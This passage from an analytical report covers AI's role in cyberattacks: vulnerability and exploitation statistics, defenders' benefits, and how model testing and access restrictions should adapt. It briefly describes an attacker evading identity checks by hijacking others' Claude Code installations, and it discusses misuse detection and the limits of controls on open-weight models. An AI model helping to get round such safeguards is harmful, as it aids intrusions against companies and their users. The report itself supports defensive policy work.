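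Most flaws are recorded because someone reported them so that the developer could fix them, so a rise in records does not by itself mean a rise in danger. Part of the increase also comes from changes in how organisations report flaws (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. Of the 1,061 that Garrity identified, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general.

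Garrity concluded that the effect of AI on exploitation had been "real but modest". Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, similarly said in October that the explosion in discovery hadn't led to one in exploitation. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as a working part of an attack.

Those judgements may already be out of date. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If the November total of 1,363 uses the same definition, the average since July has been more than 190 a month. The true increase could be much smaller, because the definitions may differ and a list can grow when researchers learn of older attacks. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers suggest that AI may be helping attackers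 turn published fixes into attacks.

Counts of exploited flaws also miss much of what unskilled attackers do. The campaign against 600 firewalls would not appear in them, because it relied on weak passwords. A flaw in one company's own website often has no public record either. In IBM's broader count, one in four malicious breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 involved AI, 56% more than the year before. But "involved" could mean anything from writing a deceptive email to running the whole attack.

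The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that attacks in the autumn of 2026 exposed tens of millions of personal records and that one cut off cloud services for 495 companies and local governments. Investigators haven't established how much AI contributed to many of these attacks. The bank breaches had not caused material financial losses by October, and no case described here caused large-scale physical harm.

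Defenders benefit from the same models. A small software project that can't afford a security team can now ask a coding agent to check its code for flaws. Garrity thinks giving defenders better models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, because they can find flaws before releasing a program, but they accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the developer has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and an attacker needs only one user who hasn't installed it.

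### What this means for testing and restrictions

Safety testers often try to measure the most that a model can do, which may require experts to build a harness for it. When harnesses were scarce, such a test showed what a few skilled groups could achieve. A test with a plain agent shows something closer to what a novice could achieve. A high score on it is more worrying in one respect, because far more people could get the same result. AISI did little to tune the models in its comparison and thinks it slightly underestimated the open ones. Such limited tuning is reasonable for judging what ordinary attackers could do.

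Giving a plain agent one attempt would still be too weak a test. The hacker in the website campaign used a downloaded platform and let each attack run for about a day. Testers should therefore also try the best public harnesses, allow many attempts where success is easy to recognise, and report the cost. When results can't be checked automatically, they need to test novices as well as agents, to find out whether a person can use what the agent produces. Testers still need expert-built harnesses to estimate what a government or a well-organised criminal group could do.

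Restrictions on models also become more important. The shortage of engineers protected everyone without any law or company having to enforce it. Once a general agent or a free download can replace those engineers, keeping a specialised harness secret provides much less protection, and safety depends more on who can use the model and whether anyone notices misuse.

Checking users' identities would not be enough. The man who breached 14 companies had taken over other people's installations of Claude Code, so his requests could appear to come from a legitimate developer. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect patterns across many steps, such as an agent carrying out an attack unsupervised, in addition to blocking individual requests. Stricter controls also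 hinder defenders, who need many of the same abilities, so Anthropic blocks fewer requests from verified professionals.

None of this works on an open-weight model after its release. A developer has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe to publish, and defenders have perhaps four to seven months to prepare before open-weight models gain the abilities that closed models already have. In biology and chemistry, controls on materials and equipment apply whichever model a person uses, so they will matter more if restrictions on models last only a few months.
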